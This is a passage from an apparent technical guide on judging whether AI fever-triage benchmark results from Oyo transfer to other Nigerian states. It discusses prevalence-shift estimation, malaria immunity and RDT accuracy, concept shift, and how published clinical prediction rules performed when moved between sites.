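- Llama 3.3 70B: 34% to 84%
- Llama 3.1 8B: 43% to 93%

The ranges overlap too much for the benchmark to rank the three models for this clinic. The estimate of 21 unnecessary referrals a day is just as uncertain. With this case mix, Claude Sonnet 4.6 might make as few as 10 or as many as 35.

Statistical methods are unlikely to reveal such a gap. *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping* (2026) examines datasets that classify tumours by different standards. When a dataset's standard had no label for one type of tumour, the methods tested did not detect the problem, and the researchers had to correct it from the dataset's documentation. Clinic registers can have the same defect. A register with no category for Lassa fever will show no Lassa cases, however many there are. Before anyone calculates a score, local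 clinicians should therefore list the illnesses they see and compare that list with the benchmark's.

The choice of categories matters even for illnesses that the benchmark includes. Reweighting by urgency level assumes that the new state has the same mix of emergencies as the benchmark. In Kebbi, however, more emergencies will be meningitis in the dry season, and more will be severe malaria after the rains.

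Suppose the 23 emergencies Llama 3.1 8B recognised were 18 of the 30 meningitis cases and 5 of the other 70. The model would then recognise 39% of emergencies in a month when meningitis caused 60% of them, but only 10% in a month when meningitis caused 5%. Reweighting by illness and urgency together accounts for this difference, although some categories would have very few vignettes. Gabriel and Olawuyi have published the models' stored answers, so users can count the errors by illness.

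### Estimating the new case mix from the model's answers

A real calculation needs the clinic's actual share of patients in each urgency category, but registers do not record how urgently each patient truly needed care. Researchers can estimate these shares from a model's answers on patients whose correct category is unknown. Their methods all assume pure prevalence shift, meaning that the shares differ between places but the mix of patients within each category does not.

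Black-box shift estimation, the method of Lipton and colleagues, needs only the model's final answers. Epidemiologists used a forerunner of it in the 1960s. It has three steps:

1. On cases with known labels, measure how often the model gives each answer to each category of patient.
2. Run the model on unlabelled patients at the new clinic and count its answers.
3. Solve for the mix of patients that would produce those counts.

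The method works only if the model answers differently for different categories. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rates every emergency REFER NOW, but it also gives that rating to 85% of same-day cases, so its answers barely distinguish the two groups. Lipton and colleagues suggest merging categories in such cases. After merging, the model refers 97.5% of the benchmark patients who need referral and 47.5% of those who do not. If it refers 52% of patients at a clinic in Kebbi, the share *q* who need referral satisfies

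0.975*q* + 0.475(1 − *q*) = 0.52

which gives *q* = 9%.

That estimate is very uncertain because the 47.5% comes from only 40 vignettes. The true rate could be anywhere from 33% to 63%, which would put the answer anywhere from zero to about 30%. If the model had referred 45% of the clinic's patients, the equation would have given minus 5%. Lipton and colleagues replace negative results with zero, but a negative result also suggests that there are too few data or that the assumptions are wrong. Their error bound shows that the estimate improves with more labelled cases, more unlabelled patients and a model that separates the categories more clearly.

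A missing illness causes a larger error. Suppose 10% of the clinic's patients need referral, 40% have uncomplicated malaria and 50% have other mild fevers, and the model refers 70% of this last group. It would refer about 64% of all patients, and the equation would give 32.5% as the share who needed referral. That is more than three times the true share, and data from more patients would not correct it.

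IyàwóBench's vignettes are synthetic, while a clinic's records contain omissions, spelling mistakes and unusual combinations of symptoms, so the model may make different errors on real records even in Oyo. Error rates from real, labelled patient records would be a much better starting point for the recalculation.

An easy check is to compare the findings in the reweighted benchmark cases with those in the clinic's patients. If only the mix has changed, the two should be similar. If 60% of the reweighted cases have a positive RDT but the figure in the clinic's register is 35%, something else has changed, and the estimated mix is unreliable. Lipton and colleagues describe a formal version of this comparison that covers all the findings at once.

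### Estimating it from the model's probabilities

If a model gives probabilities, an official can use more of the information in each answer. A patient with a 51% chance of malaria and one with a 99% chance both count as "malaria" in black-box shift estimation, although the second is far stronger evidence. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, use the probabilities themselves in a procedure called expectation-maximisation (EM):

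1. Start by guessing that the new clinic has the same mix as the training data.
2. For each patient, multiply the probability of each category by the guessed share divided by the training share. Then rescale the results so that they add up to one.
3. Average the adjusted probabilities over all patients. The average is the new guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

For example, a model trained on equal numbers of malaria and non-malaria cases gives four patients malaria probabilities of 90%, 40%, 30% and 20%. The average, 45%, becomes the new guess. This is slightly below the 50% in the training data, so step 2 lowers each patient's probability a little, and the next average is 42%. The guess eventually settles at about 35%. In practice, four patients are far too few, but the calculation is the same with more.

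Saerens and colleagues compared EM with the older method of correcting counts, which black-box shift estimation builds on. They trained a small neural network on equal numbers of cases from two categories and applied it to samples with different mixes. In artificial data where one category's true share was 10%, EM estimated 14.7% and the older method 18.1%. They then used three medical datasets in which the true share was 20%.

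| Dataset | EM estimate | Older approach | Accuracy before adjustment | Accuracy after EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24.8% | 31.3% | 67.4% | 76.3% |
| Breast cancer | 18.0% | 26.2% | 91.3% | 92.0% |
| Liver disorders | 24.6% | 21.5% | 68.0% | 75.7% |

EM was closer on two of the three and always improved the network's accuracy. Errors of two to five percentage points were tolerable here, but an estimate that far off would be useless for telling whether emergencies make up 1% or 3% of a clinic's patients. When the mix had not changed, adjusting made accuracy very slightly worse, so Saerens and colleagues recommend a statistical test for a change before adjusting.

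EM depends on the quality of the model's probabilities. If a model gives every patient a zero chance of meningitis, EM will estimate that nobody has it, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. EM also has the same problem with missing illnesses. Newer methods may be more accurate. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, 2026) reports better estimates than EM on two standard image sets, handwritten digits and small photographs. Neither set resembles clinical data, and Zhang's method also needs probabilities.

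Recalculation is harder for language models because nobody knows the case mix of their training data. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, studied models that return a probability for each option in a list instead of writing text. In place of the training mix, they used the average of a model's predictions over a development sample. They applied EM to a commercial model called Jev on five text datasets, none of them medical. EM brought the model's stated confidence closer to its true accuracy on two datasets, by 2.7 and 1.8 percentage points, and had no clear effect on the other three. Correcting the probabilities with labelled examples helped far more.

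### Labelling a sample of patients

For most officials, labelling a modest sample will be simpler and safer than either method. Dockès and colleagues note that a few examples are often enough to estimate the share of each category precisely, because there are usually few categories. If clinicians reviewed 400 randomly chosen patients and judged 8 to be emergencies, the estimated share would be 2%, with a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. Uneven sampling can make better use of clinicians' time. They might review every patient with a danger sign and one in ten of those without, then count each reviewed patient without a danger sign ten times. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) recommends ensuring that the sample covers the main patient groups.

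The sample needs to include patients whose outcomes the clinic does not already know, because clinics usually learn the outcomes of patients they referred or tested, who are sicker than the rest. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, developed a correction that gives more weight to patients with known outcomes who resemble those the clinic rarely follows up. In hospital intensive care records, it estimated a model's performance in a new population more accurately than methods that ignored the problem. However, the correction requires a record of everything that influenced who received a test. It also assumes that the same findings imply the same outcome in both places, which differs from assuming pure prevalence shift. Following up a random sample of patients avoids the need for the correction.

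Even a good sample leaves a range of plausible mixes, and Flores and colleagues recommend evaluating a model across the whole range instead of for a single mix. The official should also calculate the expected number of errors across that range. If emergencies rise from 1% to 3% of patients and same-day cases fall from 9% to 7%, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B changes by less than one percentage point. But over 100 days at a clinic with 50 patients a day, the number of emergencies it delays rises from about 39 to 116.

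## Checking whether the same illness looks the same and needs the same decision

The recalculation in the previous section works only if each illness looks the same in the new state as in Oyo. That is doubtful for malaria, because people who catch it often become partly immune. Immunity changes a sick child's temperature, how many healthy children test positive, and probably which severe forms of malaria reach a clinic.

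### How immunity changes ordinary malaria

Repeated malaria infection makes the body better at keeping the number of parasites down and able to tolerate more of them before a fever starts. Rodriguez-Barraquer, Arinaitwe and colleagues (2018), in *Quantification of anti-parasite and anti-disease immunity to malaria*, measured both effects in 773 Ugandan children from three places, where a typical household received about 2, 8 and 51 infectious mosquito bites per person a year. According to their model, a one-year-old who receives 10 such bites a year will have a fever with as few as 3,700 parasites per microlitre of blood, while a child over six who receives 150 may have no fever with more than 60,000.

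Small children still fall ill from most infections. At 50 bites a year, an infection visible under the microscope causes symptoms in about 92% of one-year-olds but only 51% of ten-year-olds. The other infected ten-year-olds carry parasites without feeling sick.

Children in the place with the fewest bites did not fit the pattern, because they tolerated more parasites than children with moderate exposure. The area was rural and had much more malaria until a few years earlier, which may explain this, although Rodriguez-Barraquer and colleagues could not exclude other local causes. A modelling study, *Severe outcomes of malaria in children under time-varying exposure*, also concludes that the risk of severe disease depends on past exposure as well as current prevalence. Malaria has fallen steeply in Nigeria since 2010, so children in two states with the same survey figure today may have different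 levels of immunity. The older survey rounds are therefore worth adding to the state profile.

Immunity also affects what a health worker sees. *Patterns of inflammatory responses and parasite tolerance vary with malaria transmission intensity* (Ademolue, Aniweh and colleagues, 2017) compared 173 children with confirmed malaria at outpatient hospitals in three parts of Ghana.

| | Accra (low transmission) | Navrongo (high, seasonal) | Kintampo (high all year) |
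|---|---|---|---|
| Median temperature | 38.8°C | 38.0°C | 37.1°C |
| Median parasites per microlitre | 21,805 | 46,351 | 70,215 |
| Mean haemoglobin, g/dL | 10.5 | 9.8 | 9.6 |

At least half of the Kintampo children had no measurable fever when they arrived, although they had three times as many parasites as the children in Accra. Age does not explain the difference, because the Accra children were about two years older, and older children usually run lower temperatures with the same number of parasites. Other differences between the hospitals might explain it. For example, more parents in Kintampo may have given their children fever medicine before the visit.

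In Tanzania, by contrast, a very high temperature was the best sign of malaria. De Santis, Kilowoko and colleagues examined 1,005 feverish children at two outpatient clinics, about 10% of whom had malaria (*Predictive value of clinical and laboratory features for the main febrile diseases*, 2017). A temperature of 40°C or more multiplied the odds of malaria by 8.4. Recent travel was also a useful sign, as expected where many patients catch malaria elsewhere. Neither sign is likely to help much in a place like Kintampo. The Tanzanian study admitted only children with a temperature of at least 38°C, which would have excluded more than half of the Kintampo children.

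IyàwóBench takes its ranges of vital signs from Oyo patients. If the Ghanaian pattern also holds in Nigeria, children with malaria in Zamfara will on average be cooler and paler than those in the vignettes. None of these researchers tested a triage model, so nobody knows how much these differences would change a model's errors.

### How severe malaria changes

The two forms of severe malaria that matter most here are cerebral malaria, in which the child falls into a coma, and severe malarial anaemia, in which the child has lost so many red blood cells that the blood can't carry enough oxygen. A health worker may well overlook the pale palms and tiredness caused by anaemia, but can hardly overlook a coma.

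The largest recent comparison, *Malaria hospitalisation in East Africa* (Kamau, Paton and colleagues, 2022), covers 52,684 malaria admissions of children under 15 at 21 hospitals. It groups the areas around the hospitals by the share of children aged two to ten who carried malaria parasites.

| Children carrying parasites | Under 5% | 5–9% | 10–29% | 30% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean age at admission, months | 50 | 47 | 42 | 34 |
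| Admissions with severe anaemia | 8.6% | 5.4% | 27.0% | 14.8% |
| Admissions with cerebral malaria | 4.2% | 5.3% | 3.1% | 0.6% |
| Deaths among children with cerebral malaria | 13% | 14% | 14% | 14% |

Kamau and colleagues adjusted their prevalence figures to match microscopy, so the Nigerian microscopy results are the right comparison. Lagos belongs in the first column and Oyo in the third. Zamfara, at 29.0%, is on the border between the third and fourth. It probably belongs in the fourth, because the Nigerian survey covers only children under five, and older children usually carry parasites more often.

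Cerebral malaria makes up a smaller share of severe cases as prevalence rises, but a child's risk of it stays about the same. Paton, Kamau and colleagues (2021), in *Malaria infection and severe disease risks in Africa*, used some of the same hospitals to calculate admissions per 1,000 children a year. The rate for all severe malaria doubled with every 25-point rise in prevalence, from about 1.0 at 25% prevalence to 2.1 at 50%. The rate for cerebral malaria stayed at about 0.19, although that estimate comes from only 135 cases. At these rates, a district with 10,000 children would have about two cases of cerebral malaria a year at either prevalence, out of about 10 severe cases at 25% and 21 at 50%.

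Older data show the same pattern for age but not for anaemia. *Age patterns of severe paediatric malaria* (Okiro, Al-Taiar and colleagues, 2009) compared 17 communities in Africa and Yemen. Infants made up about 40% of malaria admissions where at least 40% of children carried parasites, and 10% where fewer than 5% did. But the share of admissions with severe anaemia showed no clear link with transmission, and the link for cerebral malaria depended heavily on one Tanzanian site. A systematic review, *The age patterns of severe malaria syndromes in sub-Saharan Africa* (Roca-Feltrer, Carneiro and colleagues, 2010), found that cerebral malaria affects younger children as transmission rises but that the age pattern of severe anaemia does not change, whereas Kamau and colleagues found that the age pattern shifts for both.

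Kamau and colleagues left out places where nearly all malaria transmission happens in one short rainy season, as it does in much of northern Nigeria. The evidence from such places is mixed. In the Malian town of Bandiagara, 49.3% of severe cases around the year 2000 were cerebral malaria and 20.8% were severe anaemia. *Shifts in the clinical epidemiology of severe malaria* found that anaemia became the more common form after a large expansion of malaria control. If the East African pattern applied, anaemia's share should have fallen as malaria declined, although malnutrition and other illnesses also cause anaemia. In Burkina Faso, *Hospital-based surveillance of severe paediatric malaria in two malaria transmission ecological zones* found anaemia in 49.2% of severe cases and convulsions in 21.8%, almost the same as more than 20 years earlier.

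An official in Zamfara should therefore expect younger patients with severe malaria than in Oyo, but shouldn't rely on any particular ratio of anaemia to coma. IyàwóBench has 10 vignettes of cerebral malaria and 25 of other severe malaria. It would be useful to count how many of those 25 include pallor or breathlessness without reduced consciousness. If only two or three do, the benchmark provides little evidence about whether a model recognises severe anaemia.

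### What a positive RDT means in each state

The 2025 survey figures give a rough idea of how strongly a positive RDT suggests that malaria caused a fever. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, the share of malarial fevers that test positive divided by the share of other fevers that test positive. Multiplying the odds of malaria before the test by this ratio gives the odds after a positive result, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

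If the test is positive in every malarial fever, and children with other fevers test positive as often as the young children in the state's survey, then the likelihood ratio for a positive result is 1 divided by the proportion of those surveyed children who tested positive.

| State | Likelihood ratio of a positive RDT | Chance that malaria caused the fever, if it causes 30% of all fevers | Chance that a child with meningitis tests positive by coincidence |
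|---|---|---|---|
| Lagos | 67 | 97% | 1.5% |
| Oyo | 4.4 | 65% | 23% |
| Kebbi | 2.1 | 47% | 48% |
| Zamfara | 1.6 | 40% | 64% |

The third column uses the same share of malarial fevers, 30%, for every state to show the effect of the test alone. Among 100 feverish children in Zamfara, 30 would have malarial fever and test positive. About 45 of the other 70 would also test positive, so malaria would be the cause of fever in only 30 of the roughly 75 children with positive results. In reality, malaria surely causes a larger share of fevers in Zamfara than in Lagos. But even if the shares were 60% and 10%, the chance that a child with a positive result had malarial fever would be 70% in Zamfara and 88% in Lagos.

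The last column matters most for safety. A health worker who sees a positive RDT may treat the child for malaria and look no further, and a model can make the same mistake. For example, a model that recognised 95% of meningitis cases when the RDT was negative but only 75% when it was positive would have an overall sensitivity for meningitis of about 95% in Lagos, 90% in Oyo and 82% in Zamfara, although it would assess any given child the same way in all three. Reweighting by illness would not reveal this drop, because the states differ in the share of meningitis cases with a positive RDT.

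Based on Oyo's survey figure, about 7 of the benchmark's 30 meningitis vignettes should have a positive RDT, compared with about 19 based on Zamfara's. If hardly any do, the benchmark cannot measure how a model handles meningitis with a positive RDT, the combination that Zamfara's health workers would meet most often.

These estimates depend on assumptions that are only roughly true. The survey tested children under five during and just after the rains, whereas meningitis comes mainly in the dry season and affects many older children. The figure of 64% may therefore be too high for a small child in March, and nobody has published an equivalent figure for a ten-year-old. Some of the surveyed children also had malarial fever on the day of the survey, which makes the survey figure slightly too high for the others. However, it could be too low for clinic patients, who may be more likely than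 other children to have recently taken malaria drugs and still test positive.

The test also misses some malarial fevers. If it detected 90% of malarial fevers, the likelihood ratio of a positive result would fall only a little, to 60 in Lagos, 3.9 in Oyo and 1.4 in Zamfara. Negative results would lose more of their value, because they would no longer exclude malaria. They would be weakest in Zamfara, where they would divide the odds of malaria by less than four, compared with nearly ten in Lagos.

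Sensitivity can be much lower than 90%. Ndyomugyenyi, Magnussen and Clarke (2007) found in *Diagnosis and treatment of malaria in peripheral health facilities in Uganda* that an RDT detected only about 65% of the infections seen under the microscope in a low-transmission district. The result looks odd because the test detected 89% of the lightest infections but 65% of the heaviest, which should be easier to find. Damaged tests or misread slides seem more likely explanations than a general weakness of RDTs, but either problem could also occur in a Nigerian clinic.

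### Estimating how many fevers malaria causes

The same reasoning gives a way to estimate malaria-attributable fever. Let *m* be its share of all fevers, *f* the share of feverish children who test positive, and *a* the share of children without fever who do. All the children with malarial fever test positive, and so does a share *a* of the rest:

*f* = *m* + (1 − *m*)*a*

Solving for *m* gives

*m* = (*f* − *a*) / (1 − *a*)

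*Accuracy of a rapid diagnostic test on the diagnosis of malaria infection* gives a high-transmission example from clinics in Burkina Faso. In the rainy season, 64% of patients with fever had malaria parasites, as did 34% of patients with no recent fever. The formula gives (0.64 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34), or 45%, so malaria caused fewer than half of the fevers, although nearly two thirds of the feverish patients were infected. In the dry season, the figures were 22% and 16%, and the formula gives 7%. The researchers' more detailed calculation gave 44% for the rainy season and 2% for the dry season, so the simple formula worked well in the rains and less well when malaria was rare.

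In the Kenyan highlands, where malaria is rare all year, *Sensitivity of fever for diagnosis of clinical malaria in a Kenyan area* (Mutanda, Cheruiyot and colleagues, 2014) found parasites in 6.5% of patients with symptoms and 0.1% of people tested in the community. The formula gives 6.4% here, so malaria explains the symptoms of nearly every patient who tested positive. The patients had any of 11 symptoms, not necessarily fever, but this hardly matters with so few healthy carriers.

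A more sensitive test finds more coincidental infections. *Estimating malaria attributable fraction using quantitative PCR in a longitudinal cohort* used a method that detects parasite DNA at levels far too low for an RDT. In eastern Uganda, malaria had caused only 58% of the fevers in people with detectable parasites. The share was 72% in children under five and 45% in adults, and it was generally lower in areas with more malaria. To account for coincidental infections, researchers often count a fever as malaria only above a certain number of parasites, as *Malaria attributable fractions with changing transmission intensity* explains. The best cut-off can vary by season. *Malaria Morbidity in High and Seasonal Malaria Transmission Area of Burkina Faso* puts it at about 3,000 parasites per microlitre in the high season and 1,350 in the low season. An RDT doesn't give a parasite count, so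 neither a health worker nor a model can apply such a cut-off to its result.

An official could use the formula with clinic registers, but should be careful in high-transmission states. If 80% of feverish children at a Zamfara clinic test positive and *a* is the survey's 63.9%, malaria causes 45% of the fevers. But if the test catches only 90% of malarial fevers, the denominator becomes 0.9 − *a* and the estimate rises to 62%. For an Oyo clinic where 40% test positive, the same correction raises the estimate only from 22% to 26%. If a smaller share of feverish children test positive at the clinic than in the survey, the formula gives a negative number, so the two groups are not comparable. Testing some children who come to the same clinic for injuries or vaccinations would give a much better value for *a*.

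### How test accuracy changes with season and patients

The RDT's sensitivity, treated so far as fixed, can change within one place in a few months. Diarra, Nébié and colleagues (2012) showed this in *Seasonal performance of a malaria rapid diagnosis test at community health clinics*, which compared an RDT with microscopy over 3,219 visits by feverish children under five at two clinics in Burkina Faso.

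| | Low season | High season |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| Specificity | 87.5% | 77.2% |
| Children positive by microscopy | 41.0% | 73.3% |

The test missed 7 of every 100 infections in the rainy season and 25 of every 100 in the dry season, so measuring it only in the rainy season would underestimate how many it misses in the dry season. Part of the reason is that infected children had almost four times as many parasites in the rainy season, and the test detects heavy infections more easily. Parasite numbers don't explain the whole difference, because among children with 100 to 500 parasites per microlitre, the test still detected only 41% of infections in the dry season, compared with 67% in the rainy season. Diarra and colleagues suggest that the climate may have damaged some of the tests.

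The test was OptiMAL, which detects a protein that only living parasites make. Most RDTs in Africa instead detect HRP2, a protein that stays in the blood for weeks after treatment. Their specificity probably falls even further in the rainy season, because more children have recently recovered from malaria. The exact percentages therefore don't apply to Nigerian clinics, but test accuracy there probably also changes with the season.

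Similar changes occur in other areas of medicine. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites a review of 23 meta-analyses, in about a third of which test accuracy varied significantly with prevalence. On average, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each one-point rise in prevalence. At that rate, specificity could be 4 to 20 points lower where prevalence is 40 points higher. Sensitivity often rises with prevalence, but less consistently.

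Sensitivity and specificity change when the kinds of patients with and without the illness change. Prevalence alone affects neither, because sensitivity is measured only in people with the illness and specificity only in people without it. In an example from the same article, a positive exercise test for heart disease had a likelihood ratio of 17.0 in people with normal or low blood pressure and 3.8 in people with high blood pressure. Likewise, the group without malarial fever includes many more parasite carriers in Zamfara than in Lagos.

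A triage model is also a kind of test, so its error rates may change in the same way. Until someone tries the model on local patients, the official can only recalculate with different error rates and see which ones matter. At the illustrative clinic with 50 fever patients a day, a model that referred an extra 10% of mild patients would add about 450 unnecessary referrals in 100 days. A model that missed an extra 10% of emergencies would delay care for about 10 more emergency patients in the same period.

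### Why emergencies may transfer better than mild fevers

Arguably, these differences matter less for the patients in most danger. A child in a coma needs a hospital whether the cause is malaria or meningitis, and whether the clinic is in Lagos or Zamfara. Guidelines for childhood illness also generally treat convulsions and an inability to drink as reasons for urgent referral, whatever the cause. A model that relies on such danger signs can triage these patients without information on the cause of the fever, so neither the local prevalence nor the RDT result should affect its answer.

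In the East African study's hospital data, cerebral malaria, severe anaemia and malaria with laboured breathing were dangerous at every level of transmission. At each level, 13% to 14% of children with cerebral malaria died. Deaths from the other two conditions varied more, but Kamau and colleagues found no significant difference between levels for either.

The argument is weaker for emergencies without an obvious danger sign. Early meningitis may cause only fever and headache, and a child with severe anaemia may simply seem tired. In these cases, the right decision depends on how likely a serious illness is, and a coincidentally positive RDT can lead to the wrong one. An official should therefore ask for separate results for emergencies with and without a clear danger sign. If the model scores well on those with a clear sign, it is reasonable to expect similar performance in another state.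 The model needs local testing on those without one, and also on mild fevers, where the right decision depends much more on what other illnesses are circulating.

### When the same findings need a different decision

Even if malaria looked identical in two states, the correct triage level might differ. This is concept shift, and the most common cause is probably an outbreak. Take an eight-year-old with fever, a headache, a negative RDT and no danger signs. Let *p* be the chance that the child has meningitis, *H* the harm of keeping a child with meningitis at the clinic, and *C* the cost of an unnecessary referral. Referral is the better choice when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means when

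*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

If missing a case of meningitis is 200 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the threshold for referral is 0.5%. A child whose chance of meningitis is 0.1% in an ordinary week would not need referral, but should go to hospital if an outbreak raises that chance to 2%. These numbers are invented, but the case counts for Kebbi and Oyo show how much the risk of meningitis can vary. Where Lassa fever is circulating, a fever that persists after malaria treatment may call for isolation and a laboratory test, even if the patient's condition is no more urgent than before.

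Distance can raise or lower the threshold for referral. If the journey costs three times as much, the threshold in the example rises to about 1.5%, and a child with a 1% chance of meningitis should go to a nearby hospital but not to a distant one. But a child who gets worse overnight in a remote village may not reach a hospital in time, which increases *H* and is a reason to refer earlier. The benchmark's labels also depend on some access to care. A family living three hours' walk away may not manage the next-day review that TREAT HERE requires, and a clinic without transport cannot carry out REFER NOW in time. In remote areas, reviewers should judge how urgent a case is separately from where the patient should go.

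The right decision also depends on what a clinic can treat. IyàwóBench labels all 20 pneumonia vignettes REFER TODAY, but WHO's guidelines for childhood illness allow clinics to treat pneumonia with oral antibiotics when there are no danger signs. If a state's clinics have the antibiotics and follow that rule, the benchmark would count a model's correct decision to treat such a child at the clinic as an error.

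If Oyo and Zamfara follow the same national guidelines, and those guidelines make no exception for local conditions, the official triage level for a given set of findings is the same in both states. A benchmark whose labels come from those guidelines then has no concept shift between the two. But it only measures whether a model follows the guidelines, and guidelines can fit some regions badly.

Uganda had such a rule in the early 2000s. Health workers in areas of both high and low transmission were to treat any fever without another obvious cause as malaria, even after a negative blood test. In the low-transmission district that Ndyomugyenyi and colleagues studied, all 1,627 patients with suspected malaria received malaria drugs, but only about a quarter met the study's strict definition of the disease, which required a raised temperature at the clinic. About half of the patients tested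 had parasites in their blood, so even by this broader measure, about half of those tested probably did not need the drugs. Only 27.5% of the patients with a negative blood test received an antibiotic, so some may have gone without treatment for a bacterial infection. A model that followed the guidelines exactly would have made the same mistakes.

Clinicians from the new state should therefore give each vignette two labels, one for what the guidelines require and one for what they would want for the patient. Where the two differ, they should write down the reason, such as an outbreak, a long journey or a missing drug. The official can then score the model's stored answers against both sets of labels. But if a patient should stay at the clinic in an ordinary week and go to hospital during an outbreak, no model can be right both times from a vignette that gives neither the place nor the month.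 Reviewers should set such vignettes aside until someone adds those details.

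## Learning from triage rules and prediction models that were moved between sites

Researchers have often moved clinical rules and prediction models between sites, and their results give some idea of how much accuracy a triage tool could lose between Oyo and Zamfara. These results also help show whether prevalence is the cause. Prevalence alone does not change sensitivity or specificity, so when either changes between sites, something else must also differ: the mix of patients within the sick or well group, how the illness presents, how staff record it, or the care patients receive.

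### Fever rules in Tanzania

Keitel, Kilowoko and colleagues (2019), in *Performance of prediction rules and guidelines in detecting serious bacterial infections*, tested nine rules and guidelines on the 1,005 feverish Tanzanian children whom De Santis and colleagues also studied. Cultures, X-rays and other tests showed that 16% had a serious bacterial infection, meaning one that needs antibiotics. The table gives results for six of the nine.

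| Rule or guideline | Origin | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMCI | WHO, for clinics with few resources | 36.7% | 70.3% |
| ALMANACH | Tanzania, based on IMCI | 63.3% | 63.2% |
| NICE fever guideline | United Kingdom | 83.7% | 25.5% |
| Bleeker rule | Netherlands | 81.0% | 40.8% |
| Rotterdam model, 15% risk cut-off | Netherlands | 49.7% | 66.4% |
| American Academy of Emergency Physicians | United States | 68.1% | 63.5% |

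None of the nine guidelines separated patients with serious infections from those without them well. A positive result from the American guideline, the most informative of the nine, multiplied the odds of a serious infection by only 1.87. IMCI, WHO's guidelines for childhood illness, missed nearly two thirds of the serious infections, although WHO designed it for clinics like these.

The mix of infections explains much of IMCI's poor result. According to the published percentages, it identified all 31 children with pneumonia but only 29 of the other 133 with a serious infection. Health workers using IMCI count a child's breaths, but they have no sign to check for urinary infections, the most common serious infection in the group. If pneumonia had caused half of the serious infections, IMCI's sensitivity would have been about 61%. Even that figure is on the high side, because Keitel and colleagues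 X-rayed only children who already met WHO's clinical definition of pneumonia, so they could not count any cases that IMCI's breathing signs had missed.

Malaria raises C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation in the blood that both Dutch rules use, so a child with malaria can look like a child with a bacterial infection. When Keitel and colleagues left out the children with malaria, the specificity of the rules that use this marker rose by only three to five percentage points. Since only about one child in ten had malaria, the effect among those children was larger than this overall change.

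The two sets of results imply that the Rotterdam model correctly ruled out serious bacterial infection in 71% of the children who had neither malaria nor a serious bacterial infection, but in only about 30% of those who had malaria alone. If malaria caused 60% of the fevers without a serious bacterial infection, the model's specificity would fall from 66% to about 46%, even though its accuracy within each group would not change. An official can predict such a drop by calculating specificity separately for each illness and weighting the results by how common each illness is locally.

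Differences in measurement are harder to correct. The Bleeker rule gives points to a child who looks ill, but the closest entries in the Tanzanian records were "lethargy" and "very sick child". Those words describe a sicker child, so the rule probably gave some children too few points.

### Fever rules within Europe

Rules can also fail between neighbouring countries. In *How well do clinical prediction rules perform in identifying serious infections* (2013), Verbakel, Van den Bruel and colleagues applied four rules and two national guidelines to the records of 11,023 children in Belgium, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. One rule, a five-stage decision tree, flags a child if the doctor senses that something is wrong, or if the child is breathless, has a very high temperature, has diarrhoea, or is between 15 and 29 months old.

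| Setting | Children with a serious infection | Sensitivity of the decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch after-hours family doctor service | 4% | 90% |
| One British and one Dutch emergency department | 5% and 12% | 76% in one, 88% in the other |
| Dutch emergency department, fever without a clear cause | 23% | 89% |
| British children's assessment unit | 38% | 23% |

Sensitivity was about the same at 4% and 23% prevalence but much lower at the British assessment unit, so prevalence does not explain the pattern. A separate pneumonia rule also performed worst there, detecting 27% of cases compared with 66% to 94% elsewhere.

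Both rules rely on the doctor's instinct and on breathlessness. The records often lacked these entries, so Verbakel and colleagues substituted similar ones, such as the doctor's general impression of how sick the child was, which may explain part of the failure. But they made similar substitutions in other datasets where the rules did much better, so the unit's patients or way of working probably mattered too.

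The NICE guideline, by contrast, caught at least 87% of serious infections in all four European datasets that had enough information to test it, including the one from the assessment unit. But it did so by flagging almost every child, and at the Dutch after-hours service at least 90% of all the children were false alarms. Its sensitivity in Tanzania was only slightly lower, at 84%, and its specificity there was also poor. A tool that flags almost everyone can therefore keep its sensitivity in a new place and still be of little use for deciding who can stay at the clinic.

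### Prevalence as a shortcut

A shortcut is a clue that predicts the right answer in the training data without showing what is wrong with the patient. For example, if most patients with fever at one clinic have malaria and few at another do, a model can score well by learning which clinic each patient attended.

Mariki, Mkoba and Mduma (2022), in *Combining Clinical Symptoms and Patient Features for Malaria Diagnosis*, trained models to recognise malaria from symptoms and details such as age and month of visit. They used 2,556 patient records from the Tanzanian regions of Morogoro, where they put malaria prevalence at 15%, and Kilimanjaro, where they put it at 1%. The best models were right for 87% of patients in Morogoro, 95% in Kilimanjaro and 82% in the combined data.

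Mariki and colleagues tested each regional model only on patients from its own region, so these figures do not show how well a model works in other regions. The Morogoro model might do much better or much worse in Kilimanjaro.

In the combined data, the patient's area of residence was the most useful predictor, ahead of fever and every other symptom. Mariki (2023), the doctoral thesis behind the paper, explains that this entry actually recorded which of four health facilities the patient had attended. Using it is reasonable, because a doctor would also consider malaria more likely in Morogoro. But the model would have no suitable value for a patient at a fifth facility, and its predictions would still reflect the old malaria rates after those rates had changed.

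The work also does not establish which symptoms matter in which region, because its reports of them conflict. A table in the paper lists cough and joint pain among the ten best predictors only for Morogoro, and dizziness and confusion only for Kilimanjaro. Part of the paper's text is inconsistent with the table, and one passage of the thesis assigns the two lists to the opposite regions.

Stronger evidence comes from an older study, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), which used chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. About 34% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% at each of the other two, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Indiana University.

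The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A model trained on images from both Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two places, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. Just ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image would have given an AUC of 0.861. The models could have used this shortcut, because they could identify an image's hospital almost perfectly.

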